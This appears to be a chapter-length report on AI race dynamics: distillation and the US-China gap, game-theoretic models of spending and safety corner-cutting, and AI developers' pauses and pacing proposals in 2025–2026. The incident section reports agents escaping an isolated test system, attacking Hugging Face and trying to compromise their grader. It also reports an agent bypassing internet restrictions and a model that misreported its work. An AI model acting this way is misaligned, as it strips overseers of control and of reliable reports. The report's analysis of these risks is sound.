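Leading developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that succeed. This takes a lot of compute. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that is behind can train its model on the resulting answers and skip most of the trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

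In that case DeepSeek distilled its own model, which is common and legitimate. OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Hindustan Times reports that by September Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five firms in five months. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the number of messages doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

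Estimates of how much distillation helps vary. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that it gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times. The two views are fairly close, because if distillation halves the gap, China would still make nearly all its progress without it, just six or seven months later.

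Distillation also can't put a follower ahead. In the model, diffusion weakens as the gap closes and disappears when the gap reaches zero, so a follower needs an advantage in resources or a discovery of its own to overtake the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly gave this reason for banning his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models (AI Under Heaven, *The Imitation Trap*). He said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. The ban may also have been meant to avoid angering the White House.

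In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that China has such an advantage in resources. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is little use for training without advanced chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so developers in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western material.

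China may also put less priority on building the most capable models. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate more on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. A cheap model that lags seven months in capability can still gain users, especially if it is free to download.

### What could change the balance

American developers have recently tried to reduce diffusion. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that these measures cut the amount of harvested data by 90–99%. Hindustan Times puts the cost to Anthropic at perhaps 5–7% of its revenue, so the defences slightly reduce the revenue that helps a leader stay ahead.

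Followers can get around these defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. When an agent writes software, the customer can still see the code and most of the actions it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. Anthropic expects attackers to find new methods.

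Even a permanent end to distillation would take time to widen the gap. The second and third rows of the table roughly match the Institute for Progress's estimates, since 9 points is about seven months at the recent pace and 18 points is about 13.5 months. In that example, the gap reaches only 12.5 points, or about nine months, after a year. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware also estimated that China might fall nine months behind, but partly for other reasons, including reduced access to rented chips. It is unknown how fast the real gap would adjust.

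Losing access to other developers' models might also push Chinese companies to do more original research. Hindustan Times suggests this is one reason American developers may come to regret their defences.

Holding back the strongest models works differently. Suppose that the leader keeps its newest $H$ points of capability internal, and that followers can learn only from what it has released. Diffusion then acts on $G-H$ instead of $G$, and the gap settles at

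$$G = \frac{b+dH}{d-a}.$$

If a developer in the second row holds models back for an extra six months (8 points), its true lead rises from 9 points to 18.6. The gap between released models rises only to 10.6, so outsiders might hardly notice the change. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that a six-month delay would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. Both arguments leave out leaks, theft, and the money the leader loses by selling an older model.

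The resource advantage may change too. By the Institute for Progress's figures, losing half its chips would set a follower back about three months. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, much of it rented abroad, so access to those chips matters a great deal. How a country divides its chips also matters, because AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued in 2025 that the important quantity is the compute in a single project. It estimated that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. If four equally large Chinese companies pooled their chips, each would gain two doublings of compute, or about six and a half months.

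In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects Chinese developers to stay near the frontier without those controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both kinds of control, but its argument points in the same direction as the other estimates. A 24-month lead is nearly twice the 13 months that compute alone would give, so reaching it would probably take a larger advantage in chips or a stronger feedback loop from automated research.

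We can't tell from the present gap how close such a change is, because the gap depends only on the difference between diffusion and self-reinforcement. A developer with $b=9$ settles at a lead of 9 points if $a=0.2$ and $d=1.2$, but also if $a=1.2$ and $d=2.2$. Halving diffusion raises the final gap to 22.5 points in the first case but starts a runaway lead in the second. The new defences against distillation could eventually help to tell these cases apart. If they work and other conditions stay much the same, a gap that widens and then levels off would suggest weak self-reinforcement, while one that keeps widening faster would suggest that only copying by rivals had been limiting the lead.

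## The conditions under which rivals escalate

The model of the gap took each developer's effort as given. In practice, a follower that sees the lead widen can spend more, spend less or give up, and the leader can keep up its effort or reduce it.

### Spending to win a prize

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock used the formula from the earlier example of independent attempts, $n/(n+m)$, to study rivals who spend money on winning a prize and can't recover it, win or lose. If two rivals spend $x$ and $y$ on a prize worth $V$, the first expects a profit of

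$$V\frac{x}{x+y}-x.$$

Spending one more unit pays as long as it adds more than one unit to the expected winnings. The best reply to a rival who spends $y$ is therefore

$$x=\sqrt{Vy}-y.$$

For a prize of 100, this gives:

| Rival spends | 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best reply** | 9 | 16 | 24 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

Two rivals who both value the prize at 100 end up spending 25 each. Each wins half the time, so each expects a profit of 25. If they spent only 1 each, they would have the same chances and each would expect a profit of 49. But either could then raise its expected profit to 81 by spending 9 while the other still spent 1, so low spending doesn't last without an agreement.

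Extra spending by one side leads the other to spend more only up to a point. If a rival raises its spending from 4 to 16, the best reply rises from 16 to 24, which is an arms race in the strict sense. If the rival raises its spending from 25 to 64, the best reply falls.

Now suppose one rival values the prize at only 25, perhaps because it lacks the chips to serve many customers with a better model. That rival then spends 4 and the other spends 16, so total spending falls from 50 to 20. The higher spender wins 80% of the time. If it spent 25 instead of 16, its rival would do best to spend nothing.

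A head start has a similar effect. Suppose both rivals value the prize at 100, but one would still be ahead by some number of Elo points if they spent equally. If $p$ is the leader's chance of winning, each spends $100p(1-p)$.

| Leader's advantage in Elo points | Leader's chance of winning | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 100 | 64% | 23.0 |
| 400 | 91% | 8.3 |
| 800 | 99% | 1.0 |

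A small lead hardly reduces spending, but a very large one nearly ends the contest. Even the leader spends less, because it would probably win anyway. The size of the prize matters as much as the size of the lead. With a prize of about 2,550, both sides would spend 25 even if one led by 800 points.

In some contests, spending slightly more than a rival greatly improves the odds of winning. Tullock's formula represents this by raising each side's spending to a power. With an exponent of 2, outspending a rival two to one gives odds of four to one, compared with two to one when the exponent is 1. Two equal rivals then each spend half the prize's value, so neither expects a profit. Trading firms that compete over millionths of a second face a more extreme contest, because the firm whose message arrives first takes everything.

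With an exponent of 2, no fixed pair of spending amounts is stable if one side is even slightly behind. A follower 100 points behind, for example, would have to spend 46 for a 36% chance of winning 100, so it would rather quit. But if the leader were sure of that, it would spend almost nothing, and the follower could return by spending little. Each side therefore has to make its spending unpredictable.

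### When a small lead ends the race

Research usually takes years, and rivals can react to each other during that time. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when one firm's head start makes the other give up. They began with a case in which a patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two, and a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience. If both firms keep working, the one that started first always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable whatever the other does. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once, however small the head start and even if its chance of discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

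The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. In a second model, the firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. A follower that gets lucky in the first stage moves ahead, and this possibility can keep it in the race.

In a third model, each firm learns what the other has done only after a delay. Suppose that a patent is worth 100 and that in each period a firm can take one step for 8 or sprint two steps for 20. Fudenberg and colleagues' formulas then give the following results:

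- Two firms that are level with four steps to go both sprint. Each pays 40 for an even chance of the patent, which leaves an expected profit of 10.
- If one firm has four steps to go and the other has six, the follower drops out. The leader takes single steps, pays 32 and keeps 68.
- If the leader has three steps to go and the follower has four, the follower drops out about 90% of the time and otherwise sprints. The leader sprints a third of the time in case the follower does.

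As the delay before a leader can respond to a follower shrinks to zero, a firm that is behind always drops out. Secrecy can therefore prolong a race, because a leader who can't see a follower speeding up can't respond in time.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a race with two equally difficult stages in which firms can choose any level of effort. The leader spends more than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower more to gain. In their simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its effort. It was most likely to quit when the prize was small or the fixed cost of staying in was high.

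AI developers have often leapfrogged one another to take the top position, so a developer a few months behind has good reason to expect another chance at it. These models therefore predict that it will keep spending.

### Richardson's arms race

In the contests so far, rivals stop when the prize no longer justifies the cost. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied arms races between the world wars, described states that simply react to each other. If $x$ and $y$ are their levels of arms, then

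$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ky-\alpha x+g,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=lx-\beta y+h.$$

Here $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The constants $g$ and $h$ stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a state arm even against an unarmed rival. Arms settle at a fixed level if

$$\alpha\beta>kl,$$

so that restraint outweighs reaction. If reaction outweighs restraint and both sides have grievances, arms grow without limit. In both rows of the table, the states start with no arms, $k=l=1$ and $g=h=10$.

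| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=\beta=2$ | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| $\alpha=\beta=0.8$ | 11.1 | 41.1 | 319 | No limit |

Stability depends on the product of the two sides' reaction strengths, so a race can stay stable if one state reacts weakly. If $\alpha=\beta=1$ and one state's reaction strength is 2, arms levels still settle as long as the other's is below 0.5.

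The starting point matters when reactions are strong. Suppose goodwill replaces the grievances in the second row, so that $g=h=-10$. Two states that each begin with fewer than 50 units of arms will disarm completely, while two that each begin with more than 50 will arm without limit.

Richardson's model sets no limit on what states can spend and leaves out what they would gain by winning. It also has no point at which a state wins, so a state arms faster the further behind it is. Tullock's formula predicts that a follower facing a strong rival will spend less the further behind it falls. A company that needs to show its investors a return probably behaves more like Tullock's rivals, while a state that fears attack probably behaves more like Richardson's states.

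### Cutting corners to finish first

Rivals can also gain speed by skipping tests and precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the premise behind most models of this problem, that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) is faster and easier when developers disregard safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ measures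 hostility. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

Suppose that there are two teams and that neither knows any capabilities, including its own. Both choose the same level of safety, so each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster is now higher by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

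$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac12,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s=\frac{\mu}{2e}.$$

With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they were half as hostile, they would take full precautions.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$. It would then get about $s-\Delta$, compared with $s(1-e)$ if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if $s$ is at most $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or full safety if $\Delta$ is at least $e$. At $e=1$, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk.

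The next table gives the chance of disaster according to Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Hostility ($e$) | Importance of capability ($\mu$) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
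| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less hostility and a greater role for capability always reduce the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

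In this model, races are safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader that knows its rival is close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is more favourable to openness. In its model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Races in which every state knows all capabilities are safer on the whole than those in which each knows only its own, except when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

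Keeping capabilities secret also has drawbacks that neither calculation includes. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements between teams, which would otherwise reduce hostility.

### When unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who copy whoever does well, much like the populations in the earlier simulations, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams work out the best strategy. Developers race in pairs over a number of rounds towards a large final prize. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and works $s$ times as fast, but with probability $p$ it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

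If the final prize is near, it outweighs everything a developer earns on the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each round a safe developer needs to reach it, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. The average payoffs per round are then roughly as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer gets** | $150(1-p)$ | $75(1-p)$ |

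Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $50>75(1-p)$, which means a setback risk above 33%. But selection favours safety only if safe developers do better against an even mixture of both types, which requires

$$50+0>150(1-p)+75(1-p).$$

This holds only when the risk is above 78%. For any speed $s$, the two thresholds are $1-1/s$ and $1-1/(3s)$.

Han and colleagues find that when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though developers would earn more if all of them were safe. Regulation helps in this range. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Below 33%, enforcing safety lowers developers' average payoff, because it delays the prize and setbacks are rare anyway.

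Some developers in the simulation play tit for tat, where cooperating means developing safely. Their retaliation doesn't change the thresholds when the prize is near, since an early advantage is enough to win it. Adding more developers raises the upper threshold, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them develops unsafely and wins.

If the prize is very distant, the income from each round matters more and safe strategies usually spread. But if setbacks are also unlikely and the authorities might catch unsafe developers, too few developers take risks that would be beneficial on average. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring could help in such cases.

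That advice depends on whose welfare counts. They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, and even when they let a setback harm others, it harms only participants in the race. A 20% risk worth taking for two companies may not be worth it for the people who use or live with their products.

### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

Making a technology somewhat safer can lead to accidents if it persuades rivals to use something they had considered too dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect in a race between two states. Each state gradually learns more about the technology and can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states equally and is worse for each than losing the race.

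In one example, hostility is fairly low and the less powerful version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, the leader and the follower both wait, and they use only the less powerful version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety advance that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads to more reckless behaviour and a higher overall chance of disaster. Further safety advances bring that overall chance back down.

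A partial safety advance is more likely to increase risk between rivals who are not very hostile, because they are the ones holding back their most powerful technology. Very hostile states may already be deploying theirs, so making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a partial advance until they can reduce the danger substantially.

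Their results also suggest that a large gap does not always calm a race. A follower waits if it is too weak to win by cutting corners, or if it wouldn't mind much if it lost. The danger then rises if it catches up. But a hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning with poorly understood technology will gamble on it. The danger would fall if this follower caught up, because it could get the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

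The July 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of a loss, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain unsafe choices, because early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also contributed. Players could not quit, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone far behind would have preferred to.

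Rivals might avoid such a race by trading knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The agreement needs no outside enforcement, but when the rewards for leading are high, whether it works depends on how far the follower is behind the leader.

### One winner, shared disasters and known payoffs

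In most of these models, the winner gets everything. Spending in Tullock's contest depends on the difference between winning and losing. If the loser of a contest for 100 still gets 60, winning is worth only 40 more, and two equal rivals spend 10 each instead of the 25 they would spend if the loser got nothing. If the loser instead loses 100, the difference is 200 and they spend 50 each. Several AI developers now earn large revenues at the same time, which should moderate the race between them. But developers will still act as if there were one prize if they expect that whichever company automates AI research first will stay ahead permanently.

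The models also differ in who suffers in a disaster. In Han and colleagues' model, a safe developer never wins the final prize against an unsafe rival, even if the rival has a setback. That makes sense if the setback is a worldwide catastrophe that ends the race for everyone. If it only bankrupts the unsafe company, and the remaining developer can go on to collect the whole prize, the safe developer's payoff would rise from 0 to $100p$, and an unsafe developer facing another unsafe one would get $75(1-p^2)$. Unsafe development would then spread against the developers' common interest only when the risk was between about 58% and 59%, instead of between 33% and 78%.

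The risk of a shared catastrophe can also remove the reason to race. Suppose two states compete for a prize of 100, and each would lose $L$ in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 20% if one state races and 40% if both do. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both states race or neither does, they are equally likely to win.

| | Other holds back | Other races |
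|---|---|---|
| **State that holds back gets** | 50 | $-0.2L$ |
| **State that races gets** | $80-0.2L$ | $30-0.4L$ |

If $L$ is below 150, this is the prisoner's dilemma, with racing as defection. If $L$ is above 150, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Two states could agree on every probability and still behave differently if one puts $L$ at 100 and the other at 200.

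In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing underestimate its risks and may overestimate its benefits, so racing isn't in a state's own interest. They also argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race, an effect that a payoff table with simultaneous choices leaves out. At $L=100$, a state gets 60 if it races alone, 50 if both states hold back, and −10 if its racing causes the other state to race too.

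Rivals may also misjudge each other. A state that overestimates its opponent may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, drawing on earlier models. American physicists building the atomic bomb feared that Germany might build one first, though the German programme was far behind. Some of them also worried until the first test in 1945 that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy makes it harder to correct mistaken beliefs about a rival, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing itself encourages secrecy.

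The table lists the main conditions, what the models predict, and what would change the prediction.

| Condition | Predicted behaviour | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are nearly level and the winner takes most of the prize | Both spend heavily, especially if small advantages are decisive | Losing still pays well |
| One rival is far ahead and the other can't leapfrog it | The follower quits or spends little, and the leader relaxes | The follower expects defeat to be ruinous |
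| The follower is slightly behind and can leapfrog the leader | It stays in the race | It falls too far behind |
| States react to each other's arms more strongly than costs restrain them | Arms grow without limit | Money runs out, or goodwill prevails at a low level of arms |
| Hostile teams know that the race is close, and precautions are slow | The leader gives up safety to stay ahead | Capability matters much more than cutting corners |
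| A hostile follower could win with technology it poorly understands | It gambles, and the leader may deploy early | It catches up and can compete more safely |
| A large prize is near and the risk of a setback is moderate | Unsafe development spreads, and enforcing safety helps | Safe developers can still win after a rival's setback |
| A large prize is near and the risk of a setback is low | Unsafe development spreads, and enforcing safety costs developers more than it saves them | Outsiders bear much of the harm |
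| Rivals are holding back and the technology becomes slightly safer | They deploy it, and the overall risk can rise | The advance makes it very safe |
| Both sides expect a shared catastrophe to cost far more than the prize is worth | Both hold back | One side thinks the cost or the risk is much lower |

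## How AI developers behave under competition

The leading AI companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026 partly fits the prediction that closely matched rivals will race, and partly fits the prediction that fear of a shared disaster will hold them back. They rewrote safety policies with rivals in mind, but some also stopped work that was helping them compete.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI added a clause to its rules for models that could cause severe harm. The company may now adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase them. It also promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

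Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which OpenAI explained only as a response to shifts among the leading developers. The case for the clause is strongest when the danger is misuse, because someone who can already plan an attack with a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second such model. The case is weaker when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, because each careless developer adds a separate risk.

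Anthropic changed its policy more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), like the original 2023 policy, committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. The original commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

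In its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safety measures.

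This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since their leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors resembles tit for tat. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes a second justification that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that an AI model had reached a dangerous level could trigger expensive measures or a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, and even a company without competitors would have had that incentive.

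Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. This matters for competition as well as trust, because rivals have little reason to hold back in return if a company withdraws a promise once keeping it might put it at a disadvantage.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 the leading AI labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. OpenAI slowed its development unilaterally a month later.

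It did so after an accident during a test of its models' hacking skills. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated system, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework.

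OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, along with many other Astra projects that it had to move to more secure systems before resuming. The company reported significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

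Anthropic held back some work too. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed internet restrictions during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI said it cancelled the release because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*,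 2026).

A developer can pause briefly in a race and lose little, so these decisions don't necessarily contradict a simple race model. Suppose that one of the two equal rivals in Tullock's contest for a prize of 100 cuts its spending from 25 to 16. The other's best response is to spend 24. The first rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, which lowers its expected winnings by 10, but it spends 9 less, so its expected profit falls only from 25 to 24. At the recent pace of about 16 ECI points a year, even a complete stop for two weeks would set a developer back only 0.6 points. A pause of several months would be stronger evidence against a race.

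### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His essay links to a similarly titled letter from AI companies' employees, *Pacing the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

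Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. He argued that a coordinated slowdown could give developers another year or two for safety research while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

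Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Unlike a slowdown, withholding models while research continues can extend a company's true lead.

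Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He argued that each company already has good reasons to be careful, since it is liable for harm and users won't want agents that ignore their instructions. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait. He also suggested that companies could devote most of their computing power to products instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

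Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, compares a slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so Meta's refusal could mean no slowdown at all. She quotes a social media user who claims that a single defection forces everyone else to accelerate. Tullock's contest doesn't support that claim, because the best reply to an equal rival's cut in that model is to spend slightly less. A partial slowdown may also reduce the danger, as in the earlier example of a shared catastrophe, where the risk halves if only one side races. But a company that slows down while a rival doesn't becomes more likely to lose, which may be enough to stop it from volunteering.

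Others distrusted the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that keeps every company in its place suits the leader best. But Karpf accepts that a company can stand to gain from a proposal and still be sincerely concerned. OpenAI also supported the idea, even though it had been losing ground to Anthropic.

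### What made developers hold back

The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause of OpenAI's pauses. Its August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, and its September pause followed another security failure. Rivals' promises can't explain the August pause, because Anthropic and OpenAI didn't exchange theirs until September. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had always planned to act if capabilities outpaced safety. He wanted shared standards for the industry, but OpenAI was acting alone.

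An incident can stop a race by changing what developers believe about the danger. Take the earlier example, in which two sides compete for a prize of 100 and each would lose $L$ in a catastrophe, but let each side that races add a probability $q$ of catastrophe instead of 20%. Racing then pays only if

$$q<\frac{50}{100+L}.$$

If $L$ is 100, the threshold is 25%. A developer whose estimate of $q$ rose from 20% to 30% after an incident would do better to hold back, even if its rival carried on. Amodei seems to want this kind of change across the industry, since he urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

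OpenAI's written rules may also have contributed. Its 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards for any model at the Critical level during development, not only before release, so the company would have had to publicly break its own policy to continue training Astra without them. This suggests that a safety policy can restrain a company even when it contains a clause about rivals.

Zuckerberg's explanation fits some decisions better than others. Customers notice when an agent goes beyond its instructions or gives a false account of its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. They are less likely to notice how a company isolates its models during training. Liability may encourage care there, but a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, so liability gives it less incentive to prevent the worst accidents, which matter most to Amodei.

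Reputation with investors is another possible cause. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public that summer. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggested that companies sometimes become cautious before a long-awaited share sale. But a share sale can also encourage a company to release new products, so it doesn't clearly predict restraint.

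Employees also put pressure on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always became much more interested in those practices. If so, companies would be competing for staff by being more careful, whereas most race models assume that competition makes developers less careful. Amodei's account is the only evidence for this effect, and he has an obvious reason to emphasise it.

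Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit evaluators, but neither promised the other to develop models more slowly. Zvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Keeping this information secret helps a company compete, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to verify that the company is holding back on development.

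### Whether competition law prevents an agreement

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat an agreement between AI developers to pace development as an agreement to reduce output or slow innovation. A law on joint research gives such agreements only partial protection.

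Equal rivals in Tullock's contest both profit if they agree to spend less, so an agreement to slow down for safety can look from outside like a cartel avoiding the expense of improving its products. To tell them apart, a court would have to look at what the companies did with the extra time and whether they could have reached the same level of safety separately.

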